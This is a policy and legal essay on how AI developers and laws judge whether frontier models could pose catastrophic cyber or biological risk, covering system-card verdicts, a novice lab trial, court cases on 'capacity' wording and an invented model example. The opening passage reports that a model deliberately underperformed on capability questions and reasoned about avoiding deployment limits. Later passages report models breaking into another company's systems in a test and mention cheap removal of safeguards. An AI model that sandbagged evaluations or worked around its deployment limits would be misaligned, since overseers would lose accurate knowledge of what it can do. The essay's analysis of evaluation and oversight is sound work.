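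Models can also score below their actual capability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities, and documented cases in which the model reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Refusals can lower scores too, so in its biology tests OpenAI counts each refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Harding and Sharadin would instead discard refusals as non-attempts. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, and it makes a "cannot rule out" verdict more likely for a model that refuses often.

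OpenAI did use other tests to rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement, which would have meant that the model performed like a capable mid-career research engineer.

OpenAI carefully worded the system card as a statement about the evidence, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a claim about the model itself when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards were the same under either description. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and required people who often used its riskier abilities to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

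### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its evidence at that stage was experts' assessments and a few days of preliminary evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. It also said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

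Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company had also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Not all of the delay can therefore be attributed to the finding about Astra.

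On September 1, OpenAI changed its claim to say that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the change to more evidence and further evaluations. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed weaknesses. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown weaknesses. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

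This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra had done the kind of thing the threshold describes. It still leaves a gap, because one of the two ways to reach Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system but doesn't explain how many systems would be enough. OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

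OpenAI explained the threshold as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The published results on recent weaknesses came from a less restricted version that OpenAI planned to offer for defensive work, and a customer using the ordinary product might see no such results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

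OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical had less effect on the model's development than the weaker claim did. OpenAI had put its main restrictions in place in August. On August 28, four days before the announcement, it was satisfied with the safeguards and restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It released the model on September 3, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level.

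### Significant uplift below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, even though the company judged in the system card that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic also offers the model to the public in a more heavily safeguarded form, as Claude Fable 5.

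The two statements are consistent because CB-2 depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, not on whether it provides significant uplift. To reach CB-2, the model would have to enable a well-funded team to manage the whole project without recruiting any of the few world-leading specialists.

Suppose such a team has a 10 percent chance of success alone, 20 percent with the model and 40 percent with a leading specialist. The model doubles the team's chance, which is significant uplift by most standards. But it doesn't replace the specialist, because the team would still do much better with her. Uplift depends on how much the model raises the team's chance, while substitution requires the model to raise it about as much as the specialist would.

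According to Anthropic, the model mainly lacked originality and judgement. It was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that experts considered new. It also tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In a trial with five teams, every plan had at least one critical gap.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical plant disease with help from Mythos 5. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist beat all three that had one. Mythos 5 may have made up for the missing expertise, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without a specialist would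 take the top two places one time in five by chance. If it did make a difference, that result would be less likely without the model. All six teams had the model, so the exercise did not compare it directly with a specialist working alone.

Anthropic called its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace leading experts in a few areas. It therefore added filters to Fable 5 that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older model. It also warned that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without safeguards, for example by stealing it. The threshold had become a poor guide to what the company thought it should do. For a state that already employs good biologists, the uplift may matter more than whether the model can replace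 the best of them.

In the system card, Anthropic also places the burden of proof differently for the two thresholds. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, and would have classified the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Anthropic was also uncertain about CB-2, but this did not lead it to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If it had applied its CB-1 default to CB-2, it might well have treated Mythos 5 as having CB-2 capabilities.

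By September, Anthropic's language about CB-1 was firmer. In the card for the successor, Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and that it fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had already expressed similar doubt outside biology in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but added a caveat about confidently ruling that out.

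### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans and test questions can't establish whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used them.

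The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models having any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

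Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 85 percent. (The upper limit is the same as for the main measure by coincidence.) Participants with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical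 significance.

A developer can't cite this trial as proof that uplift exists or that it doesn't, because an effect of 1, meaning no uplift, lies well inside the interval, which also includes an increase of two and a half times. The result counts against very large average effects. If "meaningful uplift" meant making a typical task five times as likely to succeed, the trial would be good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide it, but if it meant one and a half times, the trial would leave the question open. OpenAI and Anthropic have not defined "meaningful" numerically, so it is unclear how much the trial should reassure them.

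The trial bears directly on the decision about Claude Opus 4, which was among the models participants could use. But participants could switch between models, so the trial did not measure the effect of Opus 4 by itself. They were also not very good at using the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled or persistent person might have got much more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, a real novice would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do.

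### Acting before the evidence is in

The best argument for precaution is that good evidence can arrive too late. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would already have sold the model for months without them. Precaution worked in the case of Astra. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and kept the model under tighter security during that time.

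Precaution can also be worthwhile when the danger is improbable. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm if the model has the capability. They are worth buying if the chance that it does is above

50 million ÷ 2 billion = 2.5 percent.

On this view, "ruled out" should mean that the chance a model has the capability is too small to justify acting on it, rather than that it is zero. Neither company has published the probability at which it considers a capability ruled out, so outsiders can't tell whether the phrase means below 1 percent in one system card and below 20 percent in another.

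The main objection to a precautionary trigger is that it can reward poor evidence. A developer that has already decided to apply the safeguards gains little from an expensive study of whether its model needs them. Anthropic acknowledges something close to this in its June system card, saying that it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place, because less depends on the answer. This is a reasonable use of a limited testing budget, but the public learns less about what the model can do. A company can also earn praise for caution by using a label that commits it to no checkable factual claim.

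A trigger that requires proof has the same fault in a worse form, because a company with poor tests also avoids the safeguards. The incentives also depend on how burdensome the safeguards are. OpenAI had a strong reason to study Astra further because the restrictions were delaying its most important product. A company has much less reason to find out whether filters are needed when they affect only a small number of biology questions.

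The label can also become permanent. OpenAI repeated the wording about "definitive evidence" in its GPT-5 system card, and in February 2026 it was still treating its newest models as High in biology. Removing the label would require strong evidence that the capability is absent, which is hard to get. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model, the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a trial of roughly 320 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. By the time such a trial was finished, the developer would probably be selling a more capable model that the result didn't cover.

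Permanent safeguards would burden legitimate users as well as criminals. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Similarly, a biologist loses the model's help when a filter blocks their question, even if the model could never have helped anyone make a weapon.

Developers could limit both problems by stating in advance what evidence would change their decision. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but it did not specify what result would be enough. A framework could also set different rules for different sources of doubt. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its label because the model passed every test the company had set, and more tests of the same kind would not have ruled out the danger. But if a company can't rule out a danger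 because it has done little testing, the framework could require safeguards and set a deadline for better tests.

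## How courts have read similar words in other laws

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have interpreted "could pose a catastrophic risk" or "high-impact capabilities". The closest lawsuit concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law compels speech, destroys its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. In March, a federal judge concluded that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The company has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free speech ruling could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court could strike down all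 three on that ground without interpreting their risk wording.

xAI had cited a complaint about biased data as evidence of California's aim. The judge replied that the complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the bill's text. A court that treated SB 53's drafting history the same way would probably pay more attention to the committee analyses than to Anthropic's letter of support.

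For now, lawyers arguing about the frontier AI phrases must rely on rulings about similar words in other laws. The most useful rulings concern telephones, guns, video recorders and ice cream.

### Telephones with the "capacity" to dial automatically

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an autodialler, which it defines as equipment with the "capacity" to do certain things. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission decided that equipment could have this capacity even if it needed extra software first. The Commission excluded equipment that could be modified only in theory, such as an old rotary-dial phone, but a smartphone needs only an app to do those things.

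A federal appeals court rejected this reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). Most American adults owned a smartphone by then, and the Act lets people sue for at least $500 for each unlawful call. The court gave the example of a woman who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and sends him a party invitation. On the Commission's reading, she would apparently have broken federal law because her phone could become an autodialler.

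The court thought that whether a device has the "capacity" to do something depended more on how much work it would take to modify it, from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment completely. It did not conclude that the word covers only what a device can do today. In the general template for modal phrases, C can therefore include modified devices, but only up to some amount of modification. President Biden's executive order limited C similarly with the words "easily modified".

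The court also noticed that the problem with smartphones depended on the Commission's second assumption, that a call could break the law if the phone was able to autodial, even if the caller had not used that function. If the law covered only calls made with that function, a broad reading of "capacity" would have affected far fewer people. Nobody had challenged this assumption, so the court did not rule on it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by tying its ban on release to risk instead of ability.

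The Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) depended on a different part of the same definition. Facebook had sent Noah Duguid automated texts about logins to an account he had never opened. The definition covers equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called". After a comma, it adds the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". Facebook's system stored numbers but did not use such a generator.

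The dispute was about scope. Let S mean that the equipment can store numbers, P that it can produce them, and G that it uses a number generator to do so. The two readings were:

Facebook: (S ∨ P) ∧ G

Duguid: S ∨ (P ∧ G)

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Facebook reads the phrase about the generator as applying to both "store" and "produce" (wide scope). Duguid reads it as applying only to "produce" (narrow scope), which would make any equipment that can store and dial numbers an autodialler.

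All nine justices agreed that Facebook should win. The Court relied first on grammar. A phrase at the end of a short list normally applies to the whole list, and the comma supported that reading. Duguid cited a competing rule that a limiting phrase applies only to whatever comes immediately before it. The Court answered that the words immediately before the phrase were "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

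The Court then considered what each reading would cover. Congress had been worried about machines that dialled emergency lines at random or tied up all of a company's consecutive numbers, but Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone. The Court compared this to using a chainsaw where Congress had meant to use a scalpel, as Shanor reports in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*.

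Duguid also warned that number generators would soon be obsolete, leaving the law with little to regulate. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the statute to suit modern technology. A court would probably also refuse to lower SB 53's compute threshold, even if developers had learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

The *Duguid* ruling did not settle how far "capacity" extends. It left open, for example, whether an ordinary phone already has the capacity to use a random number generator if it could download an app that provides one.

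### Guns that "may readily be converted"

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers a weapon that will fire a projectile, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The word "readily" limits which conversions count. Some manufacturers took the view that the Act did not cover kits of parts that buyers assemble at home, and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, the federal firearms agency, ATF, adopted a rule that applied the Act to such kits. To decide whether a buyer could readily convert one, ATF would consider how much time, expertise and equipment the conversion required, how easy it was, and whether the buyer could get any missing parts.

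Manufacturers and hobbyists claimed that the Act could never cover a kit. In *Bondi v. Vanderstok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that claim by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch took his standard from the Act itself, which lists starter guns as weapons. A starter gun normally fires only blanks because its barrel is deliberately blocked, but a person with no specialised knowledge can convert it in less than an hour with a common power tool. One kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", easily met that standard. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using ordinary tools and instructions from YouTube.

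The Court did not decide how much work a kit could require and still qualify. Gorsuch compared the question to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time until it is no longer a heap. Because the challengers had claimed that no kit could qualify, one kit that clearly did was enough to defeat their claim.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, worried that a business acting in good faith might not know whether the Act covered its product. He was partly reassured because the Act punishes licensing and record-keeping violations only if they are wilful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify its product. SB 53 gives developers no comparable procedure, although in the EU a developer can argue its case when it notifies the Commission of a model.

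A starter gun is a good analogy for an openly released model with refusal training. Both already have most of what a dangerous use requires, but the maker has blocked that use. In 2024, Brookings described removing a model's safeguards in 45 minutes for $2.50. That would meet the starter-gun standard on time and cost, but it might not on skill, since a person who has never written a program could need someone else's instructions. In *VanDerStok*, the Court mentioned the YouTube videos when it discussed the pistol kit, but it declined to decide how much weight ATF could give to instructions when judging an unfinished gun frame.

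ATF's rule on gun frames excludes raw castings and unmachined bodies, even though a skilled machinist could turn them into frames. By the same reasoning, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge of virology is not "readily" convertible just because a large company could add that knowledge with 10 trillion tokens of extra training. If a developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, an attacker lacks the most important part, so ATF's factor about missing parts would weigh against finding the model readily convertible unless a theft was likely.

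The analogy fails when someone shares the converted model. If removing the safeguards takes a specialist 1,000 hours and 10,000 people download the result, the work comes to six minutes per user, and the users need no skill. A gunsmith has to repeat the work for each gun. A test based on what an ordinary buyer can do in an hour is therefore sensible for guns but too lenient for openly released models. A regulator would also have to ask whether anyone likely to publish a modified copy could make the change.

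The Gun Control Act also requires the object to be a "weapon", which the Court understood as an instrument of combat. The Act therefore does not cover an industrial tool that fires a projectile, however powerful the tool is. A general-purpose model is more like the tool than the pistol kit, because its developer built it for ordinary work. SB 53 and the EU AI Act do not require a model to be a weapon, so a developer could not avoid them by showing that it built the model for a peaceful purpose.

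### When capability protects the maker

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable for its customers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It borrowed the idea from patent law, which stops a patent holder from controlling the sale of ordinary goods that also have other uses. The Court found that recording a programme at home to watch later was a lawful and substantial use, so it didn't need to decide how much lawful use a product must have.

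A broad reading of "capable" reduced the manufacturer's liability here, but in the AI laws it usually means more duties. A developer could easily show that its model is capable of substantial harmless uses, but this would not be a defence under SB 53, because the same model might also have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Both claims can be true because each requires only that something be possible in at least one circumstance.

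The justices later disagreed about what evidence of capability *Sony* requires. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), they all agreed that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable for encouraging infringement. But six of them split three to three over whether the software met the *Sony* test. About a tenth of the files users shared appeared to be lawful. Justice Stephen Breyer thought this was enough, partly because lawful uses might grow. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted better evidence that lawful use was substantial or had a reasonable prospect of becoming so.

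A similar disagreement could arise over an AI model that has done something dangerous only in a few tests. Breyer's approach would make it easier to call the model capable, while Ginsburg's would require more evidence about what people are likely to do with it. Under Ginsburg's approach, whoever claims that the capability exists would have to prove it. The software companies made that claim in *Grokster*, but under an AI law the regulator usually would.

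### Effects that a practice is "capable of" producing

European courts have applied the word "capable" for decades. The best-known example is *Dassonville* (1974), in which Belgian authorities had prosecuted traders for importing Scotch whisky from France without a British certificate of origin. EU law prohibits national measures that have the same effect as import quotas, and the Court of Justice held that these include all trading rules capable of hindering trade between member states "directly or indirectly, actually or potentially".

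The *Dassonville* formula is about as broad as a modal phrase can be. A law that closes shops on Sundays, for example, might reduce sales of imported goods along with everything else. Traders began to challenge many kinds of national rules, and in *Keck* (1993) the Court narrowed its case law, citing this tendency. It held that rules about how shops sell goods would generally fall outside the prohibition if they applied to all traders and affected domestic and imported products equally. The Court kept the *Dassonville* formula but excluded a class of rules from it, whereas the American judges in *ACA International* rejected the broad reading itself.

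In competition law, the Court of Justice of the European Union has asked for more evidence. The Italian authority fined Unilever about €60.7 million because distributors of its ice cream had made sales outlets sign exclusivity clauses. Unilever submitted economic studies to show that the clauses did not exclude equally efficient competitors, but the authority thought it did not have to analyse the studies. The Court disagreed in January 2023, according to its press release *Abuse of a dominant position* (2023).

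The authority had to show only that the clauses were capable of restricting competition at the time, not that they had driven any competitor out. But it needed tangible evidence of this, "beyond mere hypothesis", and the company was entitled to the benefit of any doubt. The authority had to consider the circumstances of the actual market, not a hypothetical one, including how much of the market the clauses covered and whether shops could manage without Unilever's products.

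The Court held that the authority could choose its method of assessment and did not have to apply the "as efficient competitor test", which is used to determine whether a similarly efficient rival could have survived the practice. But if the company submitted the results of such a test, the authority had to assess them. It could not dismiss a study as irrelevant without giving reasons and telling the company what other evidence might replace it.

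That procedural duty could matter under the AI Act. If the Commission ignored benchmark results that a provider had submitted to show that its model is not among the most advanced, the provider could cite *Unilever*, even though the two laws have different subjects. The rule about doubt is harder to apply to the AI Act, because the authority in *Unilever* had to prove its case before imposing a fine, whereas the AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider of a model above the compute threshold.

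The *Unilever* standard is also stricter than the companies' own precautionary triggers. If a regulator had needed tangible evidence that a novice could cause severe harm with ChatGPT agent, the mixed test results might not have been enough. The evidence on Astra would have been much more likely to meet the standard. A stricter standard for fines than for safeguards is defensible because a fine punishes past conduct, while a safeguard is supposed to prevent future harm.

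### Readings that cover nearly everything

A developer that wants a narrow reading of "could pose" will probably cite the smartphone cases. It might argue that almost any frontier model could pose a catastrophic risk in some circumstance, and that the legislature can't have meant to cover them all. But the judges in *ACA International* and *Duguid* rejected the broad reading because it covered far more than the problem Congress was trying to solve, not merely because it was broad.

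Such a mismatch is less likely under SB 53 because its compute threshold already excludes nearly all software. If the phrase covered all of the handful of models above 10^26 operations, the legislature might well have intended that. The consequences are also milder, since a large developer mainly has to write a framework and follow it, while the smartphone owner in *ACA International* could have been sued over a party invitation.

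The developer has a better argument if the circumstances include unlimited retraining. With enough data and computing power, someone could turn almost any large model into a dangerous one, so almost every large model would meet the Act's test. Requiring developers to assess whether a model has such capabilities would then make little sense. But a court could solve this problem by limiting how much retraining counts, as the judges in *ACA International* and *VanDerStok* limited which changes to phones and guns counted. It would not have to exclude cases where someone has only removed the safeguards.

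The de re reading of "the most advanced" models in the EU AI Act has a more serious over-coverage problem, because the special class would eventually contain almost every model on the market. Judges who disliked an autodialler definition that covered every phone would have a similar reason to prefer the de dicto reading.

The argument doesn't always succeed. The challengers in *VanDerStok* warned that ATF might apply the same reasoning to a separate statute on machine guns and turn owners of the popular AR-15 rifle into criminals. The Court was not persuaded, partly because the government had said that AR-15 parts did not qualify under that statute. It also noted that Congress had passed the two statutes at different times and for different purposes.

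### Harder to inspect than a phone or a kit

Judges in the older cases could usually find out what the object at issue was able to do. An engineer can list the functions of a telephone system, and ATF could assemble the pistol kit and see whether the gun fired. But nobody can list all of a language model's abilities, and a new way of prompting can reveal a previously unknown ability months after release.

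It would be risky to apply the *Unilever* rule that doubt benefits the company to frontier AI. The Italian authority could collect contracts and sales figures from many businesses, but the developer of an unreleased model holds much of the evidence about it. A developer that tested carelessly would leave more doubt and so benefit from the rule. A court could reduce this problem by giving developers the benefit of the doubt only if they had tested competently, much as SB 1047 would have judged developers by the care they took.

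The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a court reads "autodialler" too narrowly, people receive more unwanted texts, but if it reads "could pose a catastrophic risk" too narrowly, a developer may not prepare for an attack that kills thousands. This difference favours a broader reading of "could pose". The Court in *Duguid* would not let the general aim of protecting privacy override a precise definition, but "could pose" is much less precise than "using a random or sequential number generator", so a judge would have more freedom to consider the Act's purpose.

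## One model under broad and strict readings

Heron is an invented language model, and the figures about it are also invented. Its developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million, has revenue of $2 billion a year and sells access to Heron through a website. The harmful task is to write a complete and correct procedure for one stage of making a biological weapon. In this example, that stage is the main obstacle for most attackers, so help with it would materially enable an attack. In each attempt, one person with a basic background in biology works for up to two days, and expert graders decide whether the attempt succeeded.

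| Conditions | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Heron as customers use it, with its safeguards on | 0.1% |
| Heron with its safeguards off and prompts written by experts | 30% |
| Heron after fine-tuning for the task | 60% |
| The same people without Heron, using the internet and a library | 5% |

It may seem odd that people do worse with the product than without it. The 0.1 percent counts only successes that rely on Heron's answers. In the other 999 attempts out of 1,000, Heron refuses or a filter blocks the answer, and the person can go back to the library. If the two chances are independent, somebody with access to both succeeds with probability

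0.1% + 99.9% × 5% ≈ 5.1%,

so the product adds about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer that simply subtracted 5 from 0.1 would conclude that Heron protects the public. (The same correction raises the gain without safeguards from 25 points to 28.5, and the gain after fine-tuning from 55 to 57. The uncorrected figures are close enough to use here.)

### One choice at a time

Suppose a phrase requires at least a 10 percent chance of success in a single attempt. Heron doesn't meet that threshold if only ordinary use counts, but it does if use without safeguards also counts. Adding fine-tuning raises its success rate to 60 percent, but Heron already meets the threshold without it.

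If the phrase requires 50 percent instead, the product qualifies only if fine-tuning counts, because 30 percent is too low and 60 percent is enough. If it requires only one success in 2,000 attempts, the product as sold qualifies, and there is no need to argue about safeguards. Lawyers could therefore spend months arguing over whether fine-tuning counts when the required success rate makes the question irrelevant.

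The choice of baseline can also change the result. Without its safeguards, Heron raises novices' success rate by 25 percentage points over the internet and a library, which meets a novice-uplift threshold of 10 points. If the baseline also includes a rival's model with which the same novices succeed 24 percent of the time, the gain falls to 6 points and Heron no longer meets the threshold.

### Ten thousand attempts

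If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 10,000 attempts with Heron's safeguards on, this gives

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

On average, about ten of the attempts succeed. The product's chance of success in one attempt is far below a required level of 50 percent, but its chance of at least one success reaches that level after 693 attempts. With the safeguards off, two attempts are enough (1 − 0.7² = 51 percent).

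Without Heron, 10,000 attempts would produce about 500 successes, and at least one success would be even closer to certain than in the figures above. The product adds fewer than ten successes to those 500. "At least one success" therefore can't show that a model made a difference. A rule that counts many attempts particularly needs a baseline, because without one it could treat any popular model as capable of almost anything.

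Real attempts are also not independent, partly because people differ. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1 percent because one person in 1,000 knows a trick that always gets past the safeguards and everyone else always fails. If 10,000 randomly chosen people try once each, at least one will still almost certainly succeed. But one randomly chosen person has only a 0.1 percent chance of ever succeeding, however many times she tries, whereas the formula gives 63 percent for 1,000 attempts.

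The developer's response also makes the attempts depend on one another. The developer may ban an account after three suspicious requests or fix a weakness after the first success, and either step makes later successes less likely. But if the person who knows the trick posts it online, successes could rise from ten to thousands before the developer notices.

### What follows under each text

In the table below, the broad reading counts Heron without its safeguards, while the strict reading counts only single attempts with the product as sold. We assume that 0.1 percent is too low to count as "reasonably capable" or to create a material risk of a disaster, and that 30 percent is high enough for both. The EU phrase depends on how a model compares with others, so its broad reading compares Heron with the leading models of 2024 and its strict reading compares it with today's.

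| Text | What numbers alone settle | Broad reading | Strict reading | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, assessment duty (vetoed) | Coverage, by compute and cost | Met | Not met | The same on both: assess, keep test records, take reasonable care over safeguards, report the answer |
| SB 53, thresholds | Coverage, by compute and revenue | Met | Not met | On both: publish a framework and follow it. Mitigations for Heron if the framework's own threshold uses the broad reading |
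| EU AI Act, classification | A presumption, by compute | Met | Not met if today's leaders are far ahead, but the provider must show this | Notify the Commission. Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents, unless the provider's argument succeeds |
| Novice-uplift threshold of 10 points | Nothing | Met, with a gain of 25 points | Not met, with a gain of 0.1 points | Stronger security and access controls on the broad reading only |

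Coverage in California is the same under a broad or strict reading. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required Heron's developer to send the attorney general its answer, yes or no, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. The reading matters most for the uplift threshold, because only that threshold triggers the company's safeguards.

ESM3, a real model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, below even the EU's compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway, because it works with specialised inputs and outputs and could help with certain stages of causing biological harm. Compute is a poor guide to a specialised model's risk, because training a model for a narrow domain can take little compute.

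To classify Heron, the Commission would need to know whether the developer has put the model on the EU market and how its general test scores compare with those of the leading models on the date of notification. The success rates don't show either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 52 fits this view only partly, because it leaves it to the provider to prove that the risk is absent.

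If the developer contested the classification, it couldn't rely on the product's 0.1 percent figure, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a ground for exemption. The developer would also have difficulty dismissing the 30 percent figure, because providers must assess the risk of biological attacks.

### Too many models or too few

Suppose ten models exceed a law's compute threshold. Two give dangerous help once someone removes their safeguards. The other eight would do so only after someone had spent $50 million teaching them virology. If the circumstances include unlimited retraining, all ten fit the phrase, and a regulator can't use it to decide which two to examine first. The developers of the other eight may have to pay for filters that mostly block biology students. Those developers also have less reason to keep dangerous material out of their training data, because their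 models would fit the phrase either way.

Supporters of a broad reading can reply that the burden depends on what the duty requires, and that testing a harmless model and publishing a report is a light burden. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) deliberately define frontier models to include those that could have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows which models are dangerous. They would include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in a single field. They acknowledge that the definition is too imprecise for regulation. Because it sets no limit on the fine-tuning, it would also cover the eight harmless models.

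A strict reading can miss abilities that people discover after release. Suppose Heron's developer tests only the product, finds the 0.1 percent and publishes the model's parameters in January. In March a student fine-tunes a copy and gets 60 percent. The developer can't recall the copies. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies under the developer's control.

If the student had used a fine-tuning service on the developer's servers, the developer could have blocked such requests. Suppose ten people a day attempt the task. With a gain of 55 percentage points, the fine-tuned model adds 5.5 successes a day. A weakness that the developer repairs in three days adds about 16 successes, while a public copy adds about 2,000 in a year.

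Supporters of a strict reading can say that developers should respond to a discovery in March by testing again then, rather than by assuming the worst in January. SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities every year, and Anderljung and colleagues want companies to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information appears. Supporters can also argue that delay, too, does lasting harm, since a later release can't help a patient who dies before a new drug arrives.

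Repeated testing is a good answer for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can act on the results. It is a weak answer once the parameters are public, because the developer can't withdraw a model it published too early, although it can still publish one it held back too long. The case for a broad reading is therefore much stronger before a developer publishes a model's parameters than before it offers the model through a website.

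### A broad trigger for testing and a strict one for release

A law can avoid much of this conflict by applying a broad reading to light duties and a strict reading to heavy ones. Whether a developer has to test a model would depend on compute. If the model could give dangerous help without its safeguards, or after modest fine-tuning, the developer would have to protect the parameters from theft and report the test results. The state would restrict release only if the planned form of release created an unreasonable risk.

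Heron's compute would bring it under the testing duty, and its 30 percent would trigger the duties to protect and report. The developer could sell access through its website if the safeguards held up, but it couldn't publish the parameters, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar design, with "reasonably capable" in the assessment and "will" in the bar on release.

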